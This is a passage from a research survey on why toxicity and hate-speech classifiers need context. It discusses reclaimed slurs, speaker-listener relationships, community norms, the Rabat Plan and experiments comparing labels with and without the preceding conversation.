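Later tests have included language models. Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset from 109 sentence templates in which LGBTQ slurs are not derogatory. Gender-queer raters judged the harm in each sentence given different information about its author. Every language model tested did worst on texts with signs that the author belonged to the group targeted by the slur, with F1 scores of at most 0.24. Since few such texts are likely to be harmful, even a moderate number of false alarms would give a low F1. Still, *Policy Over Purpose* tested newer general and moderation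 models in 2026 and also found low agreement with human judgements on reclaimed slurs.

### Offensive speech as resistance

Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* that drag queens' insults do some good. Linguists call such talk mock impoliteness, meaning impolite language that doesn't offend because of its context. Friends everywhere do this, but queer communities often use the same insults that outsiders use in earnest. Exchanging them creates solidarity and trains people to withstand hostility, which drag performers call building a thick skin.

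Díaz and colleagues compare this training with that of the Cynics, ancient Greek philosophers who insulted respectable people to expose conventions they thought foolish. Diogenes, a Cynic, is said to have hardened himself by rolling in hot sand in summer and embracing snow-covered statues in winter. The comparison is meant to show that people who seem merely rude may be preparing for adversity and criticising the norms they break. A moderator who deletes their insults would then be enforcing those norms.

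Díaz and colleagues argue that mutual recognition and consent are not enough to identify speech like the mock insults drag queens exchange, because two homophobes can also enjoy exchanging anti-gay slurs. They distinguish the two cases by the speakers' social position and what the language achieves. The drag queens use words that others have aimed at them, while the homophobes' words target people outside the conversation. Recognition and consent can also be missing within a drag community, since a newcomer may take the first insult as real malice and other members may not want to take part.

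This argument implies that a classifier needs more information than the speaker's identity. Díaz and colleagues distinguish the person who produces a message, the person who receives it, people who happen to see it and the group it targets. On a public platform, an insult between two friends can reach thousands of strangers who don't know the friends or the custom, which researchers call context collapse. Some may be hurt, and others may conclude that the slur is now acceptable for everyone to use.

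Díaz and colleagues propose that a platform may allow offensive language when it can verify that the language does no harm. A site that screens posts before publication could rarely verify this, because nobody has reacted to the posts yet. Applied strictly, the standard would leave drag queens with little more protection than they have now. Díaz and colleagues take the claim that trading insults makes people more resilient from sociolinguistic and historical work, and do not measure the effect themselves. Their case against automatic deletion does not depend on this claim, because removing a joke that both friends enjoy is a mistake whether or not it makes them more resilient.

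### MultiPRIDE: text with and without an author's biography

Text-only systems misjudge in-group speech because they lack information about the speaker, so adding it should help. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a research competition that tested this with LGBTQ-related terms. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether a post used such a term in a reclaimed way. In one track, the systems received only the post. In the other, they could also use the author's short profile biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish but not for English.

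Ferrando and colleagues gathered 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022 by searching for LGBTQ-related terms, and favoured posts that also contained words such as "pride" or "rainbow". They recruited 165 native speakers as raters, trying to balance gender and LGBTQ identity, and labelled each post by the majority vote of five raters. Krippendorff's alpha measures the raters' agreement and, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Teams trained their systems on 60 percent of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest. The score was macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed uses and the F1 for all other uses.

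| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share labelled as reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Raters' agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, post only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
| Best macro F1, post and biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | none |
| Organisers' system, post only | 0.873 | 0.700 | 0.576 |
| Organisers' system, post and biography | 0.898 | 0.697 | none |

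Biographies did not reliably help. The organisers list 24 pairs of runs, each from a single team, with and without the biographies. These include the organisers' own system in each language. Adding biographies lowered the score in 15 pairs and raised it in nine, and the median change was a drop of 0.006. The largest gain was about 0.03 and the largest loss about 0.15. The best Italian score rose by 0.004 with biographies and the best Spanish score fell by 0.04, but this comparison is less fair because different teams produced the scores.

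Ferrando and colleagues had expected an improvement, because reclamation depends so much on the writer's identity. Some teams blamed the biographies, many of which contained only generic text such as "Music lover" or "Madrid" that was irrelevant and diluted the useful words in the post. One team's small language model, trained from scratch on text without emojis, handled biographies poorly because many contain emojis.

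The wording of the posts also left little for a biography to add, especially in Italian. Every Italian test post with the altered spellings "forcio", "forci" or "forcia", which play on a slur for gay men, was a reclaimed use, while only five of the 456 test uses of "trans" were reclaimed. A system could score well by learning which words went with which label. The organisers concede that their search for words about pride may have encouraged such shortcuts. Biographies might have helped more with posts whose wording revealed less about the speaker.

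A program that called no English post reclaimed would still get a macro F1 of about 0.48, because it would do very well on the other posts, which are the large majority. The English scores are therefore weaker than they first appear. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports an English macro F1 of 0.62 for its text-only system, the average of 0.93 for other uses and 0.31 for reclaimed ones. The system found about a third of the reclaimed posts, and most of the posts it called reclaimed were not. In Spanish it found 88 percent of the reclaimed posts, but only 37 percent of the posts it called reclaimed actually were. A moderation system that relied on it to spare reclaimed slurs would also spare many other uses of the same words.

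The raters' low agreement on English limits what any score can show. One English author wrote of using a slur for trans people only when working on cars, as short for "transmission", yet the majority label for that post is "reclaimed". English had the lowest agreement and was the only language without biographies, but its posts also came from a different source and had different raters, so the missing biographies may not be the reason.

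Few teams relied on large language models. The winner in English was the only subtask winner to use one for classification. It gave Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, each post and a list of reclaimed terms. The same system scored 0.79 in the Italian text-only track, below the organisers' much simpler classifier. Adding biographies raised its Italian score by 0.013 and lowered its Spanish score by 0.011. The language model's general knowledge did not solve the problem here, but a single design using one small model cannot show how well the best current models would use a biography.

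### When human moderators have the context

People can also misjudge reclaimed words, even when they can see the context. In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the author did not endorse the insults and wanted to reclaim their power. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed the post as hate speech, restored it after an appeal and removed it again when another user reported it. Three separate moderators decided that it broke the rules.

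The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled in June 2022 that the removal was a clear error. Meta had already restored the post. Its rules made exceptions for slurs used in an empowering way and for hate speech quoted to condemn it or raise awareness. The Board worried that Meta was not applying these exceptions consistently to marginalised groups and that its guidance to moderators was inadequate. One case cannot show how often such errors happen, but it does show that collecting more context about the speaker helps little if the people or programs making the decision cannot apply it correctly.

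### What a platform can know about a speaker

The person who wrote the Arabic post explained its purpose, but most people don't state their identity before making a joke, and many use pseudonyms on social media. A platform that wants to consider identity must therefore ask its users or guess.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a large language model read each training post and its author's biography and judge whether the two together suggested affiliation or solidarity with the LGBTQ community. They trained a second, smaller model to reproduce these judgements, then combined its internal representation with that of a model trained to detect reclaimed slurs. A learned "gate" set how much weight each representation had for each post.

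In their own tests, the combined system reached a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while an ordinary classifier given the same posts and biographies reached 0.90 and 0.67. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the explicit guess about affiliation brought no measurable benefit. The smaller model's output matched the language model's guesses in 75 percent of the Italian cases and 79 percent of the Spanish ones, but nobody checked those guesses with the people who wrote the posts.

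An author's affiliation with the community is also a poor indicator of reclaimed use. The language model marked 430 of the 1,086 Italian posts as written by affiliated authors, but only 207 posts were labelled "reclaimed". Even if affiliated authors had written all 207, more than half of their posts would not have been reclaimed uses. In those other posts, they could be describing somebody neutrally or criticising others in the community.

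Guessing whether a speaker belongs to a group can reduce a classifier's total mistakes but cause it to flag more of the group's friendly messages. Suppose that members of a group and outsiders each write 500 messages containing the same slur, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them. Of the members' messages, 5 percent are hostile, compared with 80 percent of the outsiders'. The best text-only system passes everything and makes 425 mistakes. A system that knows who is a member can pass the members' messages and flag the outsiders', which reduces the total to 125. If it instead guesses membership and is right 80 percent of the time for both groups, it makes 275 mistakes. These include flagging 95 of the members' 475 friendly messages, all from members it misclassified as outsiders.

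Some of these people may have good reason to hide that they belong to the group. A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality may keep any sign of it out of his profile, and a platform that infers his orientation creates a record that could endanger him. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks of profiling people without consent and of stereotyping them. They used the guesses only to train the system and did not report results for individuals. This reduces the risk in a research project, but a platform that used the method on live posts would still be processing clues to its users' sexuality, which data-protection law may restrict.

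Asking users to declare their identity avoids having to guess it but invites false claims. If a rainbow flag in a profile exempted a user from the rules on slurs, harassers would soon add one. Checking the claims would require evidence that few people would want to give to a social media company. Díaz and colleagues also point to Rachel Dolezal, an American activist who presented herself as black until the public learned that her parents were white. People who had accepted her remarks as in-group speech then had reason to reconsider them, and a label stored earlier might no longer seem right.

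Even reliable information about speakers' identities would not resolve disagreement within groups. Some gay people use "queer" for themselves, while others remember hearing it during a beating. Either letting gay people use the word or banning it would favor one of these groups over the other. Díaz and colleagues stress that no group has a single view and that a person's identity can change over time or between situations. They recommend choosing raters who know a community's customs, protecting those raters' privacy, and letting users say which potentially offensive content they object to.

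Neither measure requires a platform to identify the author of each message. A platform can also adjust thresholds for whole communities. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each language and reports that F1 rose by two to five percentage points without retraining. A forum for drag performers could likewise set a higher threshold for insults than a newspaper does. The forum would then miss more real abuse, including abuse between its own members, because a drag queen can use the same words to humiliate a rival as to congratulate a friend.

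## Who is addressed, and in what setting

A drag queen can use the same words to humiliate a rival or congratulate a friend, depending on her relationship with the person she is addressing. A platform usually has some information about that relationship because it stores who follows whom. Radfar, Shivaram and Culotta (2020), in *Characterizing Variation in Toxic Language by Social Context*, tested how well this information separates hostile tweets from friendly ones that contain the same words.

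### Strangers and mutual followers on Twitter

Between January and March 2019, Radfar and colleagues collected about 178,000 tweets that replied to somebody, mentioned another user and contained at least one of 56 words, mostly slurs and profanity. They checked whether each tweet's author and recipient followed each other as soon as they collected it. Two of three students then labelled each of 6,774 tweets. They agreed on 85 percent, and the third student settled the rest. The students called a tweet toxic if it directed harassing, threatening, offensive or harsh language at a specific person or group, and they could look up further context before deciding.

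| Relationship | Labelled tweets | Share toxic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each follows the other | 2,179 | 28% |
| Only the recipient follows the author | 1,469 | 58% |
| Only the author follows the recipient | 1,610 | 61% |
| Neither follows the other | 1,516 | 75% |

Tweets between unconnected users were nearly three times as likely to be toxic as tweets between mutual followers. These figures cover only tweets with a listed word, so they do not show how often friends or strangers abuse each other in general. The difference may also be somewhat exaggerated, since a student who noticed that two people were friends could have labelled a borderline tweet as non-toxic for that reason. Deletion rates, which do not depend on the students' judgement, differed in the same direction. Two weeks after posting, 15.0 percent of the tweets between unconnected users had disappeared, compared with 9.6 percent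 of those between mutual followers, although people delete tweets for many reasons.

Radfar and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier with and without the relationship between users as an input. Including it raised F1 by four to five percentage points for each kind, in one case from 0.722 to 0.765. When they trained a separate model for each type of relationship, the word "stupid" strongly predicted toxicity between unconnected users (weight 6.7) but barely did so between mutual followers (weight 0.4). Some of the crudest words predicted toxicity in every type of relationship.

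The relationship between sender and recipient helps predict whether a tweet is toxic, even without the text. On these labelled tweets, a rule that flags everything except tweets between mutual followers would have an F1 of about 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 to 0.72 of the text-only classifiers. This comparison overstates the rule's value, because flagging every tweet would already give 0.69, and because every tweet contained a suspicious word, which made the text less informative than usual. The rule would also miss the roughly 17 percent of toxic tweets that mutual followers sent each other. Mutual followers may be friends, but they may also be rivals or former partners.

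### Forty-nine relationships

Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, used 49 relationships, including grandparent, landlord, rival and ex-boyfriend or ex-girlfriend, instead of whether one user follows another. Their five annotators first decided whether somebody in a given relationship might plausibly say a message and, if so, whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable. "Pull your car over!" is appropriate from a police officer but not from a complete stranger, and "You are so dumb" is probably teasing between siblings. The annotators also often found a blunt remark such as "you made a mistake there" inappropriate when the listener had the higher status.

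Two of the annotators at first agreed only moderately on appropriateness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46). Many of their disagreements were about what a message meant. After they discussed the meanings and revised their answers, alpha rose to 0.92. People may therefore share norms about what a boss can say to an employee and still label a message differently because they imagine different conversations around it.

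The collection had 12,236 judgements. Jurgens and colleagues ran Perspective on the test messages and counted a toxicity score above 0.7 as "inappropriate". Perspective found 9.7 percent of the inappropriate cases and had an F1 of 0.16, below the 0.40 of random guessing. Flan-T5-XL, a language model that they trained on their data with the relationship included in the input, reached 0.70. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective was unlikely to do well on this test, because they had favoured messages whose acceptability varied and skipped many that would offend in any relationship. Discomfort is also broader than toxicity, since "When can I see you again?" can be unwelcome from a coworker without containing a rude word.

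To estimate how often the relationship matters in conversation, they applied their best model to 47,801 lines of film dialogue. About 19 percent of the lines that were appropriate as spoken would have been inappropriate in a different relationship. This is a model's estimate about scripted speech, and it includes some relationships in which nobody would say the line. It still suggests that relationship affects the appropriateness of a substantial minority of ordinary remarks, not just insults.

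When Jurgens and colleagues removed all family relationships from the training data, the model did poorly on messages between relatives. It did much better on workplace relationships absent from its training data, perhaps because a narrower range of topics is acceptable at work. The limits of what is acceptable between siblings or friends are harder to learn, and people tease each other most in these relationships.

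### COBRA frames: one statement, two settings

"Your English is very good" is a sincere compliment when a language teacher says it to a student. When a white man says it to a non-white colleague, it may imply that he did not expect her to be a native speaker. This is the leading example in *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Social Bias Frames. A COBRA frame starts with a statement and short, plain-language descriptions of the situation, the speaker and the listener. It then explains the statement along seven dimensions. The sample entries below come from different statements.

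| Dimension | Content | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the speaker wants to do | To give a compliment |
| Target group | Whom the statement refers to or targets | The disabled man |
| Power dynamics | The difference in social power between the speaker and the target or listener | Racial power differential |
| Implication | The biased meaning that the target may hear | Non-white people are not native English speakers |
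| Emotional reaction | Short-term feelings | Anger and annoyance |
| Cognitive reaction | Lessons drawn, later behaviour or long-term harm | Avoiding a particular teacher |
| Offensiveness | The type or degree of offence, in one to three words | Sexism |

Intent and reaction have separate entries, so a frame can describe a compliment that hurts. A single toxicity score cannot.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, invent likely settings for 11,648 statements and write the explanations, which gave 32,582 complete frames. Raters checked a sample of 567, and a majority found the explanations likely in 97 percent of cases. The researchers then trained models, CHARM, to produce such frames.

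For a harder test, Zhou and colleagues took 1,000 statements from a website where people report microaggressions, everyday slights that imply something demeaning about a group. They used GPT-3.5 to generate one harmless and one offensive setting for each statement. "That's a good girl", for instance, is praise from a parent to a daughter but demeaning from a male boss to a female employee. GPT-3.5 produced both settings for 982 statements but no harmless setting for the other 18. Raters chose the more offensive setting in each pair, and the researchers sorted the settings by keyword.

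| Setting | Share of the more offensive settings | Share of the less offensive settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strangers in public | 43.1% | 16.6% |
| Workplace | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| Friends | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Family | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Other | 21.2% | 6.2% |

The pattern agrees with the Twitter results, but it is weaker evidence because GPT-3.5 chose the settings, and a conversation among friends is an obvious choice for making a dubious remark harmless. The raters confirmed that these settings made the remarks less offensive, but the percentages do not measure how often friends or colleagues offend each other.

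Zhou and colleagues tested their models on 344 pairs of a statement and a setting, half of them offensive. These were the only pairs on which all three raters agreed, and they made up less than a fifth of the total. The last column of the next table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Offensive uses flagged | Harmless uses flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CHARM-XL, statement only | 50.0% | 72.3% | 72% |
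| GPT-3.5, with setting | 55.2% | 99.4% | 89% |
| CHARM-XL, with setting | 66.5% | 98.8% | 66% |
| CHARM-XXL, with setting | 71.4% | 96.5% | 54% |

*COBRA Frames* reports in its abstract that accuracy drops 29 percent without context, but these scores do not exactly match that figure. CHARM-XL's accuracy falls from 66.5 to 50.0 percent, a drop of 16.5 percentage points, or about a quarter. The drop from the larger CHARM-XXL's accuracy to the same 50.0 percent is 21.4 points, or 30 percent.

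Each statement in the test appears once in an offensive setting and once in a harmless one, so a model that sees only the text can score at most 50 percent. The drop in score therefore shows that the models used the settings, but not how many real messages change meaning with the setting.

With context, CHARM-XXL found nearly all the offensive uses but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, even though their innocent setting was stated. GPT-3.5 flagged almost nine in ten of the harmless uses. It tended to read too much into a statement, and in one case it inferred an insult to people of colour from an exchange that did not mention them. Context helped less on the ordinary frames, where the settings were likely ones and not chosen to change whether a statement was offensive. Raters accepted 75.5 percent of the explanations from the model with context and 66.5 percent of those from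 the model without it.

Language models wrote the settings and explanations in COBRA, as well as the statements in its main collection, all in English and from a US viewpoint. The settings are also unusually explicit. A real workplace message does not come with a note that a male manager is addressing a female subordinate, so a platform would have to find this out before it could benefit from a model that uses such details.

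### Newer models and the identity of the listener

In *Adaptive Prompting*, Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models on the COBRA data, the largest being Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. They added definitions, worked examples, step-by-step questions and other aids to the prompt. Combinations of these aids beat each aid used alone on two other collections of biased statements, but not on COBRA. Because GPT-3.5 wrote the COBRA labels, a higher score there would have meant closer agreement with GPT-3.5, and only indirectly with people.

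Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more directly in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They gave five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same jokes but swapped the identities of the speaker and listener. Four hundred of the jokes mentioned no social group. On average, the models judged the speaker malicious in 46.2 percent of cases when an able-bodied person told the joke to a physically disabled person, and in 21.4 percent when the roles were reversed.

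Kim and colleagues also varied the relationship between speaker and listener. The models wrote the listener's reply to a joke, and GPT-4o scored how well the listener had taken it, from 1 to 5. Friends always scored highest or tied for highest, so the models had evidently learned that friends may say more to each other. In one condition, a DeepSeek model's replies to a speaker from socially privileged groups averaged 2.9 between friends, 2.2 with no relationship given and 1.9 when a subordinate was joking with a boss.

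Treating the two directions differently is sometimes justified. A joke from a wealthy person to a poor one can hurt in a way that the reverse does not, and Kim and colleagues say explicitly that identical treatment is not their goal. They object to the models' confidence. The models could have answered "uncertain" but seldom did. When a white speaker told a black listener a joke about Chinese people, the models judged the speaker malicious 73.1 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, the figure was 44.3 percent, although the joke was about neither person's group.

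Kim and colleagues did not collect people's judgements of the speakers' intentions, so their study shows how strongly models react to identity but not how far these reactions differ from human ones. The study still suggests that supplying context can be risky, because a platform that adds "white man to black woman" to a message may get a verdict based largely on those five words.

### Offence that nobody intended

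Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Conflicts in Social Media Posts*, found cases of unintended offence by searching Twitter for replies such as "didn't mean to offend you" and tracing each one back to the post that had caused the offence. In one conversation, a user wrote "I hear losing weight helps reduce knee pain." The recipient answered "You don't know one thing about me", and the first user apologised.

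To take offence at this remark, the recipient has to infer that the writer thinks she is overweight and blames her for the pain. In *Rethinking Offensive Text Detection as a Multi-Hop Reasoning Problem*, Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2022) collected dialogue statements that are offensive or harmless depending on the listener and context. They argued that a system needs to reason through such steps to recognise when these statements are offensive. The same advice in a leaflet about arthritis would probably offend far fewer people.

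Tsai and colleagues ended up with 4,027 conversations and had raters score 2,401 of them for offensiveness from 0 to 100. The raters imagined themselves as the recipient and the writer as a friend they did not know well. The average score exceeded 50 in 1,306 of these conversations, or 54 percent. In many of the others, the recipient had apparently been hurt by something most outsiders would let pass.

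Classifiers trained on older data missed most of these posts. Tsai and colleagues mixed 262 of the offensive posts with 262 inoffensive tweets from the Founta collection. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, found 26 percent of the offensive posts after training on one established dataset and 14 percent after training on another. GPT-4, released in 2023, also found 14 percent when given no examples. Each model received only the post. After training on the new collection, BERT found between 64 and 83 percent, but it may partly have learned to tell the sources apart, because the offensive and inoffensive test posts came from different ones.

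An apology does not prove good faith, because a bully can also claim that no offence was meant. The method also misses recipients who were hurt but said nothing. Still, the older classifiers' low recall fits the gap between illocution (what a speaker does in saying something) and perlocution (its effect on the listener). A classifier trained to recognise attacks will miss hurtful remarks that were not attacks. The site may also need to handle such remarks differently, since a warning before posting might be enough for someone who would gladly rephrase.

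In *Relationality and Offensive Speech*, Amironesei and Díaz (2023) treat offensiveness as a property of the relations between people, much as Berezin and colleagues treat toxicity as a property of an event. They suggest looking for evidence of these relations in data that platforms already hold, such as who likes whose comments, how two users have treated each other before, and whether one blocks the other afterwards. A shared writing style could indicate that two people belong to the same community and follow the same norms.

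Amironesei and Díaz propose a research agenda and report no experiments. They acknowledge that people can imitate a community's style to mock it. Guessing someone's identity from their style would also carry the same risks as guessing it from a biography.

### Rules that differ between communities

Norms also vary between groups of strangers. Reddit consists of thousands of communities with their own moderators and rules. According to Radfar and colleagues, a 2018 study of rule violations by Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that some communities allow behaviour that others ban. Some norms hold almost everywhere on Reddit, some in several communities and some in only one. For example, a forum for history questions may remove a sarcastic one-line answer that a comedy forum would reward.

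NormVio, a dataset that Park and colleagues published in 2021, links Reddit comments that moderators removed to the community rules they broke. Many of these rules have nothing to do with toxicity, so a removed comment is not necessarily offensive. Moderators may also have missed some of the comments that stayed up. The dataset is therefore better suited to predicting what moderators will remove than to deciding what offends community members.

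In competitive games, the norms for what is acceptable can change with the setting and the audience. "I'm going to kill you" is ordinary in the chat of a shooting game, but it may be a threat if a player sends it to an opponent's private account after the match. Jurgens and colleagues' annotators accepted "Sorry, were we 2-0 against you? I forget." between rivals but not between teammates.

Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harm is not Universal* that toxicity detectors should use different definitions of harm for different communities. They studied images rather than messages, using image generators to produce 2,400 pictures of blind people, people with low vision and people with dwarfism in everyday situations. Two standard safety detectors flagged none of the pictures, but five experts who work closely with these communities found harmful portrayals in about 35 percent, such as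 blind people wearing blindfolds or adults with dwarfism drawn as children.

The models did worse than random guessing when the experts' definitions were simply added to the prompt. After further adaptation that included examples, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.50 for pictures of people who are blind or have low vision and 0.78 for pictures of people with dwarfism, compared with about 0.9 for detectors of general harms. We can't assume the result applies to conversation, because an image generator has no relationship with its audience and the same picture was harmful wherever it appeared. But it suggests that a forum should not expect a general model to apply the forum's local rules correctly just because they are in the prompt.

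### Country and decade

Some words are more offensive in one country than in another. "Fanny" is a mild American word for the bottom but a vulgar British word for female genitals. In 2022 the American singer Lizzo released a new version of a song after disabled listeners objected to the word "spaz". Many Americans used it to mean clumsiness or losing control, but in Britain and Australia it is a slur against disabled people. A classifier trained on American judgements could fail to flag the word in a message to a British teenager with cerebral palsy.

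The meaning and tone of words also change over time. "Idiot" was once a medical and legal category, and Britain's Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 used it for people with the most severe intellectual disabilities. "You are an idiot" would have been a diagnosis from a doctor of that period, but today it is a common insult or a joke. Other words, including "queer", have become somewhat less hostile. Training labels reflect how raters judged language when they labelled it, so a classifier's output can become outdated.

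Telling a language model which country a message comes from may help only a little. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with surveys from different societies, covering 15 behaviours in ten situations each. For a given behaviour and situation, the models' estimates and the survey averages had a mean correlation across societies of only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in both. The study covered everyday behaviour generally, and the models did considerably better on some behaviours than on others, so their estimates may be more accurate for insults. Until this is tested, platforms have little reason to assume that a country label will make a model's judgments match those of people in that country.

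### The six questions of the Rabat Plan

Lawyers face a similar problem when deciding whether a speech is a crime. International human rights law requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In 2012, experts convened by the United Nations human rights office agreed on the Rabat Plan of Action, which lists six factors for identifying such incitement.

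| Factor | Question for the court | What a sentence-level classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What were the social and political conditions at the time? | Nothing |
| Speaker | What standing did the speaker have, particularly with this audience? | Nothing, unless the text mentions it |
| Intent | Did the speaker mean to incite the audience against a group? | Only what the wording suggests |
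| Content and form | How provocative and direct was the speech, and in what style? | The wording |
| Extent | How public was it, and how many people did it reach? | Nothing |
| Likelihood and imminence | How probable was it that the audience would act, and how soon? | Nothing |

A classifier receives direct evidence on one of the six factors in the Rabat test. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the test sets a deliberately high threshold for criminal incitement and most toxic comments fall far below it. A newspaper may remove "You are an idiot" without examining the political situation, because the commenter loses only a comment, while a criminal conviction can lead to prison.

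Courts and moderators can also weigh a speaker's intent differently. Under the Rabat Plan, the speaker must have intended to incite, and recklessness is not enough. The most used definition of toxicity does not mention intent, so a moderator could call tactless advice about knee pain toxic even though the person who gave it would never meet the Rabat Plan's condition.

Platforms have more of the relevant evidence than they give their classifiers. They know when a message was posted, in which community, and whether the recipient follows the author. The author's follower count also gives some idea of a post's reach before anyone has read it. Intent and the likelihood of violence are much harder to establish, and a platform would need people who know the local situation to assess them.

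## What was said before: experiments with and without the conversation

Platforms can supply the earlier conversation more easily than any other context, because they already store which message each reply answers. One earlier message can change the meaning of a reply. Read alone, "A brick is more effective" sounds like building advice, but it was a reply to a comment that recommended hitting a woman in the face with a chair. To find out how often this happens, researchers collect out-of-context labels from raters who see only the message and in-context labels from raters who also see some of what came before it.

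### The labeling experiments

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) made an early comparison of comments with and without the conversation, using the discussion pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli, 2021) relabeled tweets from the Founta collection. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used comments from news sites. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022), raters sorted Reddit replies into hate, neutral remarks and counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful speech, often by quoting it).

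| Study | Messages | Context shown | Raters | Change with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, small set | 250 Wikipedia comments | Parent comment and discussion title | Two separate groups | 5.2% of labels changed; toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, large sets | 10,000 Wikipedia comments without context, 10,000 others with it | Parent comment and discussion title | Larger pools | Toxic share 0.6% without context, 1.5% with it |
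| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | All earlier tweets still available | Same pool, three months apart | Abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | Parent comment | Original raters, then five new ones per comment | 5.3% of yes-or-no labels changed; scores fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit replies | Parent comment | Two separate groups | 38.3% of labels changed; hate share rose from about 25% to 28% |

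(The 25 percent in the last row is calculated from the published breakdown.)

The share of changed labels varies so much partly because the researchers chose their messages differently. Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew Wikipedia comments at random, and nearly all were harmless with or without the parent comment. Yu and colleagues searched Reddit with a long list of hate words, so many of their replies come from quarrels, where a reader often needs to know who is attacking whom. They also used three labels instead of two, which gives raters more ways to differ. They write in their abstract that judgements changed for most comments, but the figure in the paper is 38.3 percent.

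None of the Wikipedia, news or Reddit raters saw a whole thread. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the discussion, they tended to ignore all of it. The researchers then showed only one earlier comment. To make workers read it, they asked whether it was less, more or equally toxic compared with the comment being rated. These experiments therefore measure the effect of a small part of the conversation.

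### Why the totals moved in different directions

When annotators could see the conversation, they labeled a larger share of Wikipedia comments toxic but a smaller share of tweets abusive. Xenos and colleagues found that context also lowered the toxic share on news sites. They described this as consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia study, but the toxic share rose in both of that study's experiments. Menini and colleagues correctly noted that their Twitter result was the opposite of the Wikipedia result.

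Much of the difference may come from how many messages looked offensive to begin with. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) found that 1,070 of Menini and colleagues' tweets changed label, 81 percent of them from toxic to non-toxic.

| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looked offensive alone | 11 | 1,472 |
| Of these, inoffensive in context | 4 (36%) | about 870 (59%) |
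| Looked inoffensive alone | 239 | 6,546 |
| Of these, offensive in context | 9 (4%) | about 200 (3%) |
| Offensive in context | 16 | 800 |

In both collections, a large share of the messages that had looked offensive on their own no longer did in context, while only 3 or 4 percent of the others looked worse. But so few Wikipedia comments had looked toxic on their own that the 4 percent of harmless-looking comments that looked worse in context outnumbered the 36 percent of toxic-looking comments that no longer looked toxic.

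Let t be the share of messages that look offensive alone, f the share of those that context clears, and r the share of the remaining messages that context makes offensive. The offensive share then changes by

(1 − t)r − tf

This is positive only if t is smaller than r / (r + f). With the rates for tweets, r = 0.03 and f = 0.59, the turning point is about 5 percent. The share of messages judged abusive would therefore fall in a collection where 18 percent look abusive and rise in one where 1 percent do, even if context affected each kind of message in the same way. The Wikipedia rates rest on only 13 changed labels, so the similarity between the two collections could be partly luck.

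The Reddit result doesn't fit this explanation, because about a quarter of those replies looked hateful when read alone, yet the hateful share still rose when they were read in context. The kind of conversation must matter too. Yu and colleagues deliberately included replies to comments with hate words, and a reply that looks harmless may be joining in with such a comment.

On Twitter, the earlier messages often showed that people were joking. One user planned to open a phone call by asking, with much swearing, whether anybody had dealt with his email. Another replied, "I'm fucking hanging up now." Menini and colleagues measured the correlation between profanity and the abusive label using the phi coefficient, which is designed for two yes-or-no properties. It was 0.77 for tweets shown alone and 0.39 for the same tweets in context. Raters apparently relied on swearing as a sign of abuse when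 they saw only the tweet, and relied on it much less when they could also read the earlier messages.

Anuchitanukul and colleagues examined 250 of the changed labels. Of the changes to non-toxic, 69 percent followed a neutral conversation, typically one in which people swore for emphasis. Of the changes to toxic, 42 percent followed a negative conversation, the most common setting. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance report a related pattern in news comments. The original raters were about 2.5 times as likely to call a reply toxic if its parent comment was toxic, compared with 3.4 times for raters who saw the parent.

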